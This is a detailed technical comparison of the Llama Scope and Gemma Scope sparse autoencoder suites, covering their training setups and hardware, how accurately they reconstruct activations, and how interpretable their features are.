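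On the model card, the Llama Scope team advises against using 32 of the suite's 256 SAEs, the wide attention ones, because many of their features are inactive. These SAEs have 4.2 million features, a fifth of the suite's total. OpenMOSS and the developer of Neuronpedia had seen the same problem in GPT-2 Small, an earlier and much smaller model. The team suspects that attention outputs don't contain that many features, but isn't certain.

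The team reports many inactive features in SAEs at both of the usual attention sites, including the one Gemma Scope uses. Gemma Scope's wide attention SAEs may therefore have many inactive features too. Lieberum and colleagues plot feature firing frequencies only for the residual stream SAEs, so their plots don't show whether this is the case.

### What "attention SAE" means in each suite

An attention layer contains several heads. Each head assigns its own weights to the earlier tokens and produces its own short vector. The layer joins these vectors end to end and multiplies the result by a matrix **W**ₒ, the final projection, which mixes them into a single vector. If **z**ₕ is the output of head *h* and **W**ₕ is the part of the matrix that applies to it, then

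$$\mathbf{z}=(\mathbf{z}_1,\dots,\mathbf{z}_H),\qquad \mathbf{a}=\mathbf{W}_O\,\mathbf{z}=\mathbf{W}_1\mathbf{z}_1+\dots+\mathbf{W}_H\mathbf{z}_H .$$

Gemma Scope's attention SAEs reconstruct **z**, the head outputs before the projection. Llama Scope's reconstruct **a**, the output of the whole attention layer.

**z** keeps each head's output separate. The direction of a Gemma Scope feature has a block of entries for each head, so a researcher can compare the blocks' magnitudes to see which heads the feature involves. In an extreme, invented example, two heads each output one number and the projection adds them. The outputs (2, 3) and (3, 2) are different in **z**, but both become 5 in **a**. An SAE trained on **z** can have a different feature for each pair, but one trained on **a** gets the same input for both.

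Real projections don't usually merge heads so completely, and a Llama Scope user can still work out where a feature came from. Apart from an offset, a feature's pre-activation is the product of its encoder row **w** with **a**, and this splits into one term for each head:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a}=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{W}_1\mathbf{z}_1+\dots+\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{W}_H\mathbf{z}_H .$$

Each term is one head's contribution to that feature on that token. The calculation needs the model's weights and head outputs as well as the SAE.

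Working with **a** makes it easier to follow a feature forward. In Llama, the attention output goes straight into the residual stream, so an active feature with strength *f* and direction **d** adds *f***d** to it. Researchers can compare this direction with residual-stream features, or with what a later SAE detects, without converting anything. A Gemma Scope feature must first pass through the projection, and then through another RMSNorm that Gemma 2 applies to the attention output. Its contribution to the residual stream is

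$$\frac{f_i\;\mathbf{g}\odot(\mathbf{W}_O\,\mathbf{d}_i)}{\mathrm{rms}(\mathbf{W}_O\,\mathbf{z})},$$

where **g** is the vector of gains, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and rms is the root mean square. The direction is the same on every token, but the size depends on everything else in the attention output. If the other features double the root mean square of the output, this feature contributes half as much even though its own strength hasn't changed.

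Both suites have SAEs for the residual stream at the end of a layer, after the MLP has added its output, and for the MLP output itself. In Gemma Scope, DeepMind took the MLP output after Gemma 2's final RMSNorm in the layer, so an MLP feature's direction is already the one added to the residual stream.

### Training text and token counts

OpenMOSS trained its SAEs on SlimPajama, a public collection of 627 billion tokens of text, and cut each document to 1,024 tokens. Neuronpedia lists the same dataset and context length for the narrower residual-stream SAE at layer 4. Cutting documents reduces the compute needed to run the model, but it means that no SAE in the suite was trained on activations more than 1,024 tokens into a text, so none could learn features that matter only later in a long document.

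DeepMind trained Gemma Scope on text from the same distribution as the pretraining data of Gemma 1, the predecessor of the models it was studying. This text is mostly English and isn't public. Other groups can train a new SAE on Llama-3.1-8B with the same source of text as Llama Scope, but they can't get the text used for Gemma Scope. If they compare a new training method with Gemma Scope's SAEs, any difference could come from the text instead of the method.

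DeepMind discarded the activations of start, end and padding tokens. It then shuffled the rest in groups of about a million, each enough for about 244 batches. Tokens from the same passage tend to have related activations, and without shuffling, a batch could consist of a few long passages. The team guessed that a complete shuffle wouldn't improve results much, but hadn't tested this systematically.

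Each Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 features was trained on 4 billion tokens, those with about a million features on 16 billion, and all the others on 8 billion. SAEs of different widths can therefore also differ in training length.

The Llama Scope paper and model card give no token count, and neither do the published settings for the wide residual-stream SAE after layer 7. The layer 1 folder in Fudan NLP's repository of the narrower transcoders, *Llama3_1-8B-Base-LXTC-8x*, contains checkpoints and two small settings files but no separate training log.

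The layer-7 settings allow a rough estimate of the number of training tokens. They list 78,125 steps for K-annealing, which took up the first 10% of training, so the whole run would have lasted 781,250 steps. The settings don't include a batch size, but with Gemma Scope's batch size of 4,096, the run would have used 3.2 billion tokens. To reach the 8 billion tokens of most Gemma Scope SAEs, OpenMOSS would have needed batches of 10,240. The team's training code, *Language Model SAEs*, includes a script for replicating a Llama Scope SAE, so it is the natural place to start looking for the actual number.

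### Storing activations or generating them again

DeepMind ran the Gemma 2 models in advance and saved about 20 pebibytes (PiB) of activations to disk. A residual stream activation from Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 entries, each stored in 32-bit precision (4 bytes), so eight billion activations from one site and layer take up about 100 tebibytes (TiB). The 9B model has 126 combinations of site and layer, which need about 12 PiB. The 2B model's shorter activations bring the total to 17 PiB. The rest comes from the SAEs trained on 16 billion tokens, the 27B model, and a reserve of spare tokens.

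This was cheaper than running the models again for every SAE. DeepMind calculated that storing the activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as generating them once more. Generating them takes a lot of computation. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training one takes about 6. Running all of Gemma 2 9B therefore takes about 18 billion operations per token, while training one of its SAEs with 131,072 features, or 940 million parameters, takes about 5.6 billion. One run of the model supplies activations for every site, but only SAEs training at that moment can use them unless they are saved.

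Stored activations let DeepMind try a range of sparsity coefficients, and retrain SAEs when necessary, without rerunning the language model. Lieberum and colleagues say that generating activations during training is more attractive when disk space is limited, disks are slow, or developers know the exact training settings in advance.

OpenMOSS was closer to that last situation, because it had chosen its final *K* in advance and needed only one finished SAE for each site and width. Generating activations on the fly also saved a lot of storage. If each SAE did train on 3.2 billion tokens, saving activations in 16-bit precision for the inputs and outputs at all four sites would have taken about 3 PiB. However, retraining an SAE with a different *K* means running Llama again.

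DeepMind's approach required fast disk reads, because an SAE is so shallow that it processes data very quickly. A batch of 4,096 residual-stream activations from the 9B model is about 59 megabytes, and a wide SAE processed one in 45 milliseconds, so a single training run needed 1.3 gigabytes per second. Reading the disk separately for every sparsity level would have multiplied that demand.

The team instead had training runs share servers. Each server loaded part of the data for one site and layer into memory, and all the runs for that site requested batches from it. Each run kept a record of the batches it had used. If one fell behind, for example after a crash, the server could go through the data again and supply what it had missed. SAEs that differ in sparsity therefore didn't always train on the same batches, or in the same order.

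### Hardware and parallel training

Gemma Scope took over 20% of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter language model from 2020. Most of that went into training many SAEs, none of which was especially demanding individually. At 45 milliseconds per batch, training an SAE with 131,072 features on 8 billion tokens takes about 24 hours on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. The 9B model's main grid has 126 SAEs of this width, so training them at one sparsity level would take the eight chips about four months. DeepMind trained SAEs at several sparsity levels, along with narrower SAEs and million-feature SAEs that each needed much more compute.

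Gemma Scope trained most of its SAEs on eight TPUv3 chips, and some others, especially the widest, on either four or sixteen of the newer TPUv5p chips. The two main ways to divide an SAE's training among chips are data parallelism and tensor parallelism. In data parallelism, each chip holds a complete copy of the SAE and processes part of the batch, and the chips then combine their gradients. In tensor parallelism, each chip receives the whole batch but holds only some of the features.

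For a wide SAE, tensor parallelism requires far less communication between chips than data parallelism. When an SAE with 131,072 features is split across eight chips, each chip holds 16,384 features. It computes their pre-activations, applies their thresholds, and produces its share of the reconstruction. The chips then add up their shares, each of which has 4,096 × 3,584 entries, or about 15 million. With data parallelism, they would have to combine gradients for all 940 million parameters at every step. JumpReLU suits tensor parallelism because each chip can apply its thresholds without the other chips' pre-activations.

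The narrowest SAEs, with 16,384 features, have such short training steps that sending activations to the chips would otherwise take most of the time. DeepMind used data parallelism for these SAEs so that each chip received only its part of the batch.

OpenMOSS described its approach as feasible on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor released in 2020. The memory requirements make this plausible. Llama-3.1-8B takes about 16 gigabytes in 16-bit precision. A Llama Scope SAE with 131,072 features has about 1.07 billion parameters. Even in 32-bit precision, its weights, gradients and the two running averages that a typical optimiser keeps for each parameter take about 17 gigabytes. The larger version of the A100 has 80 gigabytes, which leaves ample room for the activations.

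The settings for the layer-7 SAE also list one device for tensor parallelism and one for data parallelism. This is consistent with training on a single processor, although the team may have reset these values when it exported the weights. A university group could therefore train another Llama Scope SAE with one rented processor and no activation store. Extending Gemma Scope with DeepMind's method would require about 100 TiB of fast storage for each new site on the 9B model.

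## How accurately does each suite reconstruct its model's activations?

The published tests don't show which suite is more accurate. The OpenMOSS team and Google DeepMind tested different models on different texts, and OpenMOSS's published formula for explained variance gives higher scores than DeepMind's for the same reconstruction. The tests are more useful for comparisons within a suite. Llama Scope's SAEs matched or beat an older type of SAE while using about a third as many active features. In Gemma Scope, SAEs for the residual stream disturbed the model's predictions more than those for attention or MLP outputs.

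### Reconstruction error and prediction loss

Researchers can check how close a reconstruction is to the original activation, or how well the language model works when the reconstruction takes the activation's place. For closeness, DeepMind uses the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\mathrm{FVU}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert^2}.$$

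Here **μ** is the average activation and 𝔼 is an average over tokens. A perfect SAE has an FVU of 0, and one that always outputs **μ** has an FVU of 1. Explained variance is one minus FVU.

Delta LM loss measures how much the language model's loss rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation at one site and the later layers continue from there. The loss on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token based on the preceding text. If the reconstruction lowers *p* from 0.50 to 0.45, the loss on that token rises by about 0.105. Delta LM loss is the average rise over all tokens in the test.

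The two measures can disagree because FVU counts errors of the same length equally, though one may have little effect on later layers while another lies in a direction they depend on heavily. But delta LM loss hardly changes if an SAE misses a feature that seldom affects the next token. Lieberum and colleagues use delta LM loss as their primary metric and FVU as their secondary one, but say that researchers haven't agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality. *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, similarly calls the practical relevance of proxy metrics in general unclear.

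### Llama Scope's results

The OpenMOSS team tested its SAEs on 50 million tokens held out from training and compared them with "vanilla" SAEs, the early type with ReLU and an L1 penalty. TopK cut L0 from about 150 to 50, and the reconstructions were at least as accurate as those of the vanilla SAEs.

Shrinkage probably explains part of this gap, because a vanilla SAE can recover some of the lost strength by activating other features with similar directions, which raises L0 without adding much information. The result is good evidence that Llama Scope improved on the early method, but it provides little evidence about Gemma Scope, whose JumpReLU rule also avoids shrinkage.

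Llama Scope's SAEs with 131,072 features reconstructed activations more accurately than those with 32,768. Both sizes use about 50 features per token, but the larger SAEs have four times as many available, so the features they use can fit each activation more closely.

Some of the improvement may come from longer training. The replication script in *Language Model SAEs* trains the narrow SAEs on 800 million tokens and the wide ones on 1.6 billion, with a batch size of 2,048, so a wide SAE takes 781,250 steps. The published settings of the wide layer-7 SAE imply exactly the same number of steps, which is good evidence that the script matches the original training. If the batch size were 4,096, as in Gemma Scope, that many steps would use 3.2 billion tokens, twice the number in the script.

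Gemma Scope's SAEs were trained on about five times as much data as Llama Scope's at comparable widths. More training generally reduces an SAE's error, so if Gemma Scope is more accurate, its activation rule isn't necessarily the reason.

### Gemma Scope's results by site and width

Lieberum and colleagues computed their metrics on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. The sequences came from the same distribution as the SAEs' training text, and the researchers excluded start, end and padding tokens from the averages. For each width, they trained SAEs with different sparsity coefficients and plotted accuracy against L0. The curves show how much accuracy falls as SAEs become sparser, and allow comparisons between SAEs at the same L0.

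Delta LM loss was consistently higher for residual-stream SAEs than for attention and MLP SAEs, even though FVU was roughly similar at all three sites. This is probably because the residual stream is the only channel to later layers, so even small errors in it affect the loss.

Suppose the variance of the residual stream is 100 and the variance of one MLP's output is 5. If the SAEs at both sites have an FVU of 0.20, the residual-stream SAE introduces an error of 20 and the MLP SAE introduces an error of 1. The rest of the residual stream bypasses the MLP and reaches the next layer unchanged.

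A low delta LM loss at an attention or MLP site is weak evidence of a good reconstruction, because replacing one block's output on every token with its average (mean ablation) does far less damage than doing the same to the residual stream. An inaccurate MLP SAE can look good on this measure because the model copes fairly well without that MLP. Delta LM loss is more useful for comparing SAEs at the same site.

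Reconstruction accuracy changed smoothly from layer to layer in the two smaller Gemma 2 models.

In Gemma Scope, as in Llama Scope, wider SAEs were more accurate at a given L0. The clearest evidence comes from the SAEs of six widths trained after layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. DeepMind trained the five widest on the same number of tokens, so training length doesn't explain the differences among them.

In these suites, most features fire less often in wider SAEs. When about 50 features are active on each token, the average feature fires on one token in 328 in an SAE with 16,384 features, and on one in about 10,500 in an SAE with 524,288. Lieberum and colleagues counted how often each feature fired in 20,000 sequences and found that most of the distribution shifted towards lower frequencies as width increased, though a small group of features still fired very often.

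L0 also treats all active features as equal, though some affect the prediction much more than others. To study this, the team multiplied each active feature's strength by the slope of the correct next token's score along that feature's direction. They then converted the sizes of these effects into shares *p*ᵢ that add up to one, and calculated

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),$$

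which is the effective number of active features. If four features have equal shares, it is 4. If one has a share of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, it is about 2.6. The effect on the prediction became more diffuse as more features were active, especially in the residual stream. In a less sparse SAE, then, a person trying to explain a prediction usually has more features to account for, and can't dismiss all the extra ones as negligible.

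### Different kinds of text

DeepMind also measured delta LM loss on parts of the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources that the team hadn't used to train the SAEs. Loss rose least on DeepMind Mathematics, a set of formulaic maths problems, and most on Europarl, a set of European Parliament proceedings in many languages.

Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the SAEs do badly on Europarl because their training text was mostly English. This is plausible, since features for rarely seen languages do little to reduce an SAE's training loss. But delta LM loss can't confirm it, because the same reconstruction error could also raise the loss more on multilingual text if the model's predictions there are easier to disrupt. Comparing the FVU on different kinds of text would help separate these explanations. Anyone using Gemma Scope on other languages would do well to measure its accuracy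 on their own text first.

DeepMind trained its SAEs with 32-bit numbers, but their accuracy was nearly the same when both the SAEs and the language model used 16-bit numbers. Users can therefore halve the memory needed for the weights, which helps when running several SAEs at once.

### Transcoders and circuit tracing

Gemma Scope's transcoders for the 2B model increased the loss more than its MLP SAEs did at the same L0. This is expected, because imitating the MLP's computation without receiving its output is harder than reconstructing that output.

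However, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had found the opposite in GPT-2 Small in 2024. Lieberum and colleagues list several possible reasons for the reversal:

- Transcoders may not scale as well as SAEs to larger models or newer designs. Gemma 2's MLPs have a gate, an extra set of multiplications that GPT-2's lack.
- JumpReLU may improve SAEs more than it improves transcoders.
- Other training details may favour SAEs. The GPT-2 project, for example, didn't use the more recent methods for preventing dead features.
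- DeepMind's transcoders or the earlier project's SAEs may contain a programming error.

Given these possibilities, it is unclear whether transcoders are generally less accurate than SAEs in modern models. In the first Gemma Scope, however, replacing an MLP with a transcoder changes the model's predictions more than reconstructing the MLP's output with an SAE at the same sparsity.

Researchers who trace circuits can avoid this change in predictions by adding the error back. In *Language Model SAEs*, the code for circuit analysis replaces an activation with

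$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}+(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}),$$

and treats the part in brackets as a constant when it computes slopes. The sum equals **x**, so the model's output stays the same, but the slopes pass only through the SAE's features. The code does the same for transcoders, with the MLP's real output in place of **x**.

Reconstruction accuracy still matters with this method because the bracketed error is part of the model's computation that no feature explains. If the error is large, a circuit built from features can look complete while omitting much of what drives the output.

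### Why the published figures can't be ranked

The teams' tests differ in almost every respect that affects the scores:

| | Llama Scope | Gemma Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B |
| Test data | 50 million held-out tokens | about 2.1 million tokens from the training distribution |
| Sparsity | L0 of about 50 | curves over a range of L0 values |
| Attention site | output of the whole attention layer | head outputs before the final projection |
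| Reference for the error | squared length of the activation, in the printed formula | error from always predicting the average |
| Training tokens, narrow and wide SAEs | 0.8 and 1.6 billion | 4 and 8 billion in the main grid's 9B SAEs |

The reference for the error can change the score considerably. The formula printed for Llama Scope is

$$\mathrm{EV}_{\text{printed}}=1-\frac{\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2}{\lVert \mathbf{x}\rVert^2}.$$

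Suppose the activations at some site have an average squared length of 100, of which 40 comes from the average activation **μ** and 60 is variance around that average. If an SAE has an average squared error of 12, the printed formula gives 1 − 12/100 = 0.88. DeepMind's formula gives an FVU of 12/60 = 0.20, so the explained variance is 0.80.

The same SAE scores higher by the printed formula because that formula also counts reproducing the average activation toward the score, which an SAE can do with its decoder offset alone. An SAE with no active features and an offset equal to **μ** would score 0.40 by the printed formula and 0 by DeepMind's.

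No fixed correction can convert one score into the other. If *m* is the share of the average squared length that comes from **μ**, then

$$\mathrm{EV}_{\text{centred}}=1-\frac{1-\mathrm{EV}_{\text{printed}}}{1-m},$$

where the centred score is the one based on DeepMind's FVU. With *m* = 0.4, a printed score of 0.88 becomes 0.80. With *m* = 0.8, the same 0.88 becomes 0.40. The value of *m* can differ between models, layers and sites, so anyone making the conversion would have to measure it separately for each SAE.

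The method of averaging can also affect the score. DeepMind divides the average error by the average error of the simple prediction **μ**. Someone using the printed formula could divide the average error by the average squared length, or compute a ratio for each token and then average the ratios. In another invented example, two tokens have squared lengths of 50 and 150 and errors of 9 and 15. Dividing the averages gives 12/100, for a score of 0.88. The per-token ratios are 0.18 and 0.10, which average 0.14, for a score of 0.86. The second method gives more weight to tokens with short activations.

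OpenMOSS may not have used the printed formula to calculate its scores. The documentation in *Language Model SAEs* describes explained variance as the proportion of variance in the original activations that the SAE explains, which in statistics usually means variance around the average, as in DeepMind's formula. The documentation refers to a file called evaluator.py for the calculation. OpenMOSS has since renamed the package and updated it repeatedly, so confirming what the team did in 2024 would require the version of that file from the time of the paper.

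A researcher could make the scores more comparable by recomputing them all from the published SAEs with one formula, on the same texts and at equal L0. But the scores would still depend on the language models as well as the SAEs. For example, fifty active features might reconstruct Gemma 2 9B's activations better than Llama-3.1-8B's only because Gemma's are easier to compress.

### Accuracy on longer texts

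OpenMOSS also tested its SAEs on texts of 8,192 tokens, eight times the maximum length in training. The error rose by 12%, and L0 went from 50 to 55. L0 can vary because the released SAEs use a threshold.

Extra active features normally make a reconstruction more accurate, but here the error increased, so the SAEs were both less sparse and less accurate. The decline is still modest, since an SAE with an FVU of 0.20 would go to about 0.22 if the variance stayed the same. If the 12% increase is an average over the whole text, the increase after the first 1,024 tokens may be nearer 14%, because those first tokens, an eighth of each text, are within the length the SAEs were trained on.

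The unfamiliar length may not be responsible for the entire increase. In Gemma Scope, error depended on a token's position even within texts of 1,024 tokens. Lieberum and colleagues measured this for SAEs with 131,072 features in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. At all three sites, the error was close to zero at the very start of a text and rose quickly over the first few tokens. It then behaved differently at each site:

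- For attention SAEs, the error kept rising but was nearly flat after about 100 tokens.
- For MLP SAEs, it peaked at around the tenth token and then declined slightly.
- For residual-stream SAEs, it continued to rise and levelled off more slowly than for attention.

The team suggests that attention does more when there is more earlier text to use, while MLPs do a lot of local processing, such as recognising short phrases. If so, later residual-stream activations may be harder to reconstruct simply because they contain more information from earlier in the text. Some of Llama Scope's 12% could come from this gradual increase in difficulty. Training an SAE on texts of 8,192 tokens and comparing it with Llama Scope's at each position could show how much.

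The effect of token position on the model's predictions was less clear. DeepMind's measurements of delta LM loss by position were very noisy, but the loss may have risen slightly less on the first few tokens, particularly for residual-stream SAEs.

### Accuracy on instruction-tuned models

Most SAEs in both suites were trained on base models, but many researchers want to study instruction-tuned models. OpenMOSS tested one of its SAEs on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B and measured a Delta LM loss of 0.090, compared with 0.162 on the base model. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell by about 9% on the instruction-tuned model and 15% on the base model.

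The OpenMOSS team cautions against reading the SAE's lower figure on a model it wasn't trained on as a better fit. Gemma Scope's results show how that reading can be wrong. On user-written prompts, inserting a base-model SAE into the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B sometimes lowered the loss, making delta LM loss negative, even though an SAE's reconstruction can't be more accurate than the original activations.

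Lieberum and colleagues attribute this to later training, which teaches the model to write good responses but doesn't reward it for predicting what users will type. A reconstruction error can therefore improve its predictions of user text by accident. Delta LM loss is most informative on text that the model has been trained to predict.

For its main comparison, DeepMind had the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B generate 1,024 responses to a random sample of the instruction data used to train Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. It then reconstructed the residual stream on these responses with two sets of SAEs, one trained on the base model and the other on the instruction-tuned model. The base-model SAEs increased the loss only slightly more than the others did.

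The gap between the two sets was larger when measured by FVU, though the base-model SAEs still did reasonably well. The team tentatively suggests that instruction tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, while adding some new ones specific to chat. If the new features have little effect on the next token, a base-model SAE can miss them without raising the loss much, but missing them still raises the FVU. A researcher studying chat-specific behaviour should therefore pay more attention to the FVU than to the small difference in loss, because a base-model SAE may lack the features involved.

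The SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned model are also an imperfect standard for comparison, because their training data included no real responses. SAEs trained on actual conversations might be noticeably more accurate than either set.

DeepMind has no SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned 2B model to compare against, but the base-model SAEs also transferred well to it, as measured by FVU. On the 9B model, the team also tried rescaling the instruction-tuned activations to have the same average length as the base model's. This reduced each SAE's L0 but made the tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy very slightly worse, so users have no reason to rescale. Lieberum and colleagues suggest training the SAEs further on chat data if lower error is important, and testing them on conversations with several turns.

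## How interpretable are the features?

Most features in both suites seem interpretable, but the two teams' tests don't show which suite has the clearer ones. The OpenMOSS team looked for a shared pattern in each feature's strongest activations and found none in about 10% of the features it checked by hand. Google DeepMind asked people whether a feature has a single meaning, and measured how well a written explanation predicts where it fires. Later work on Gemma Scope found that a feature with an obvious meaning can still fail to fire where it should.

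### The two teams' tests

In *Llama Scope*, the OpenMOSS team took 128 random features from each of six SAEs, 768 in all. Three of the SAEs came from Llama Scope and had 32,768 features each, for the residual stream after layers 7, 15 and 23. The other three were vanilla SAEs at the same points. The team showed GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, the 20 contexts in which each feature fired most strongly. GPT-4o then described the feature and scored it from 1 to 5, where 5 meant a clear pattern with no exceptions, 3 meant a clear overall pattern with quite a few exceptions, and 1 meant no discernible pattern.

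The scores of the two types did not differ significantly. When the team inspected some of the features by hand, their judgments matched GPT-4o's scores, and about 10% had no pattern a person could find. The team didn't separate scores of 2 to 5 by hand because they are hard to tell apart. The other 90% may therefore include features that would score only 2, which the rubric describes as a broad theme without structure. The sample came from only three of the suite's 256 SAEs and didn't cover the wide SAEs, the transcoders or the attention and MLP sites.

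DeepMind's results come from the SAEs that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained on layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B to compare JumpReLU with TopK. The researchers also included Gated SAEs, an earlier DeepMind design that computes separately whether a feature fires and how strongly.

The human study used three SAEs of each type at each location, with L0 closest to 20, 75 and 150, for a total of 81 SAEs. Five raters each judged one feature from every SAE, in random order and without knowing the SAE's type, which gave 405 ratings. They saw examples from the feature's whole range of activation strengths and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it mostly had a single meaning. The ratings were similar for all three types, but with 135 ratings per type, a difference of up to about 12 percentage points between two types could easily be due to chance.

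The automated study was much larger, covering 1,000 features from each of 154 SAEs. For each feature, Gemini Flash, a Google language model, read passages in which the feature fired at different strengths. These strengths were converted to whole numbers from 0 to 10. The model wrote an explanation of the feature, then used it to predict the feature's strength on every token of the same passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real strengths.

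Suppose a feature's real strengths on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 4 and 0. Predictions of 0, 0, 5, 5 and 0 give a correlation of 0.92, because they are nonzero on the right tokens and miss only the difference in strength between them. Predictions of 0, 5, 5, 0 and 0 give a correlation of 0.41, because one of the two nonzero predictions is on the wrong token.

Average correlations differed only slightly between the three types, but features within each type varied widely. Layer 20 and the attention site scored lowest. An untrained SAE with random weights had a much lower average correlation, but it was still clearly above zero, so a positive score alone is not evidence that training found anything meaningful.

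| | Llama Scope | Gemma Scope, human study | Gemma Scope, automated study |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | 3 TopK and 3 vanilla | 81 of three types | 154 of three types |
| Width | 32,768 | 131,072 | 131,072 |
| Sample | 768 features | 405 ratings | 154,000 features |
| Examples used | 20 strongest contexts | full range of strengths | full range of strengths |
| Judge | GPT-4o, with people checking some | five people | Gemini Flash |
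| Question | Do the strongest contexts share a pattern? | Does the feature mostly have one meaning? | Does an explanation predict its strength on each token? |

A feature can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. For example, if a feature fires on web addresses, its strongest contexts have an obvious pattern. But if it fires only on certain parts of an address, someone who knows only that pattern will be bad at predicting how strongly it fires on each token.

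The feature fired in every passage of DeepMind's automated test, so an explanation that is too broad loses few points for covering text where the feature never fires. Gemini Flash also made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the explanation, so the score doesn't measure how well the explanation works on new text.

### Why the strongest activations flatter a feature

On average, a feature in one of Llama Scope's narrow SAEs fires about 15,000 times in 10 million tokens. The 20 strongest activations are about 0.1% of these and are probably the clearest. GPT-4o could give a feature a 5 even if its weaker activations have nothing to do with the description.

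*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a feature from layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B. An explanation based on the contexts where the feature fires most strongly described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. An explanation based on examples from the whole range of activation strengths also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. A language model then used each explanation to judge which passages the feature fires on. It was right 74% of the time with the first explanation and 93% with the second. The feature seems to respond partly to a string of letters, which the first explanation missed.

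Weak activations can also hide a real pattern. For a feature in layer 32, examples from the whole range of activation strengths led to a vague explanation about prepositions and articles, which was right 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. An explanation based on the strongest activations, about food and leftovers, was right 89% of the time. Across several hundred features, the choice of examples made only a small difference to the scores. Explanations based on the strongest activations were better at ruling out passages where a feature doesn't fire, but missed more of its weak activations.

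The OpenMOSS team acknowledges that its test covers only strong activations, which may hide an advantage of TopK. In vanilla SAEs, weak activations tend to be less related to a feature's apparent meaning, and TopK and thresholds are meant to remove them. If this works, Llama Scope's features are cleaner than vanilla ones at weaker activations, which the GPT-4o evaluation didn't cover. The finding of "no significant difference" therefore applies only to the strongest activations.

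### Automated scores from EleutherAI

Paulo and several co-authors work at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The team built its scoring system to handle millions of features. The Gemma SAEs it used are almost certainly from Gemma Scope. The paper doesn't name the suite, but these SAEs, like Gemma Scope's, have 16,000 and 131,000 features, cover all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, and were not trained on start tokens. The paper's SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B are EleutherAI's own, so their scores don't apply to Llama Scope.

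For each feature, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct read 40 short passages in which it fired and wrote an explanation. The researchers then used two main tests:

- In detection, a language model reads the explanation and decides whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage.
- In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model decides whether they are the ones on which the feature fires.

Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages in which the feature was active and 100 in which it was not. They took ten of the active passages from each tenth of the feature's range of activation strengths. Unlike DeepMind's automated test, this test penalises explanations that are too broad. Guessing gives a score of about 0.5.

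| What the explanation describes | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B SAE, 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B SAE, 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B neurons, 32 most active per token | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| SAE with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| A randomly chosen explanation | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The trained SAEs' features are clearly easier to explain than neurons or random directions, even when the neurons are made artificially sparse. This is better evidence that the features are meaningful than the number of features is. But an explanation that scores 0.74 still leads to a wrong answer on about one passage in four, and a quarter of the wide SAE's features scored 0.63 or less on detection.

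EleutherAI's Llama SAEs scored higher, with 0.81 for fuzzing and 0.83 for detection in the residual stream. Those SAEs are wider and come from a different training run, so the gap is weak evidence about whether Llama 3.1 is easier to interpret than Gemma 2.

The tests sometimes give very different results. One Gemma feature's explanation, "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", scored 0.97 on fuzzing, but the correlation between predicted and real strengths was only 0.19, because the feature fires on particular parts of a web address that aren't specified in the explanation. Fuzzing scores correlated best with human judgements of 81 explanations, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for the method that predicts strengths and 0.59 for detection.

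A feature with a low score can still have a meaning. One feature in layer 32 makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the text that triggers it has no simple pattern, and its detection score is 0.6. To find such features, the researchers strengthened a feature while the model was writing and tested whether the resulting text made the explanation easier to guess. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than those with high scores. Some Llama Scope features that look uninterpretable could be of this kind, since OpenMOSS judged them only by the text that triggers them.

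Different language models often explain the same feature differently, according to *SAGE* (2025), which proposes a system for testing several explanations of each feature in parallel. *SAGE* also says that many SAE features still respond to several distinct patterns. Differences between explanations don't necessarily affect their quality, though. In the EleutherAI study, explanations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and people had almost the same median scores. The automatic explanations that Neuronpedia shows for both suites are best treated as summaries to check against the examples.

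### Feature splitting

A wider SAE can learn concepts that a narrower one missed, or it can split a feature into more specific ones. To see which happens in Llama Scope, the OpenMOSS team started from a feature in the narrow SAE after layer 15 that fires on historical events harmful to humanity. It then looked for six features with similar decoder directions in the narrow SAE, six in a vanilla SAE of the same width, and 24 in the wide SAE.

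All 36 features concerned threats such as wars, pandemics and natural disasters. Even the least similar pair mentioned in the analysis had a cosine similarity of 0.28. For comparison, among 131,072 random directions, the same number as the wide SAE's features, the highest cosine similarity between any two was about 0.10. In this part of the activation space, features with similar directions also have related meanings.

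The wide SAE has a feature that fires only on Brexit. The closest feature in the smaller SAEs covers historical movements in general. The team takes this as evidence that wide SAEs learn entirely new features instead of just frequent combinations of old ones.

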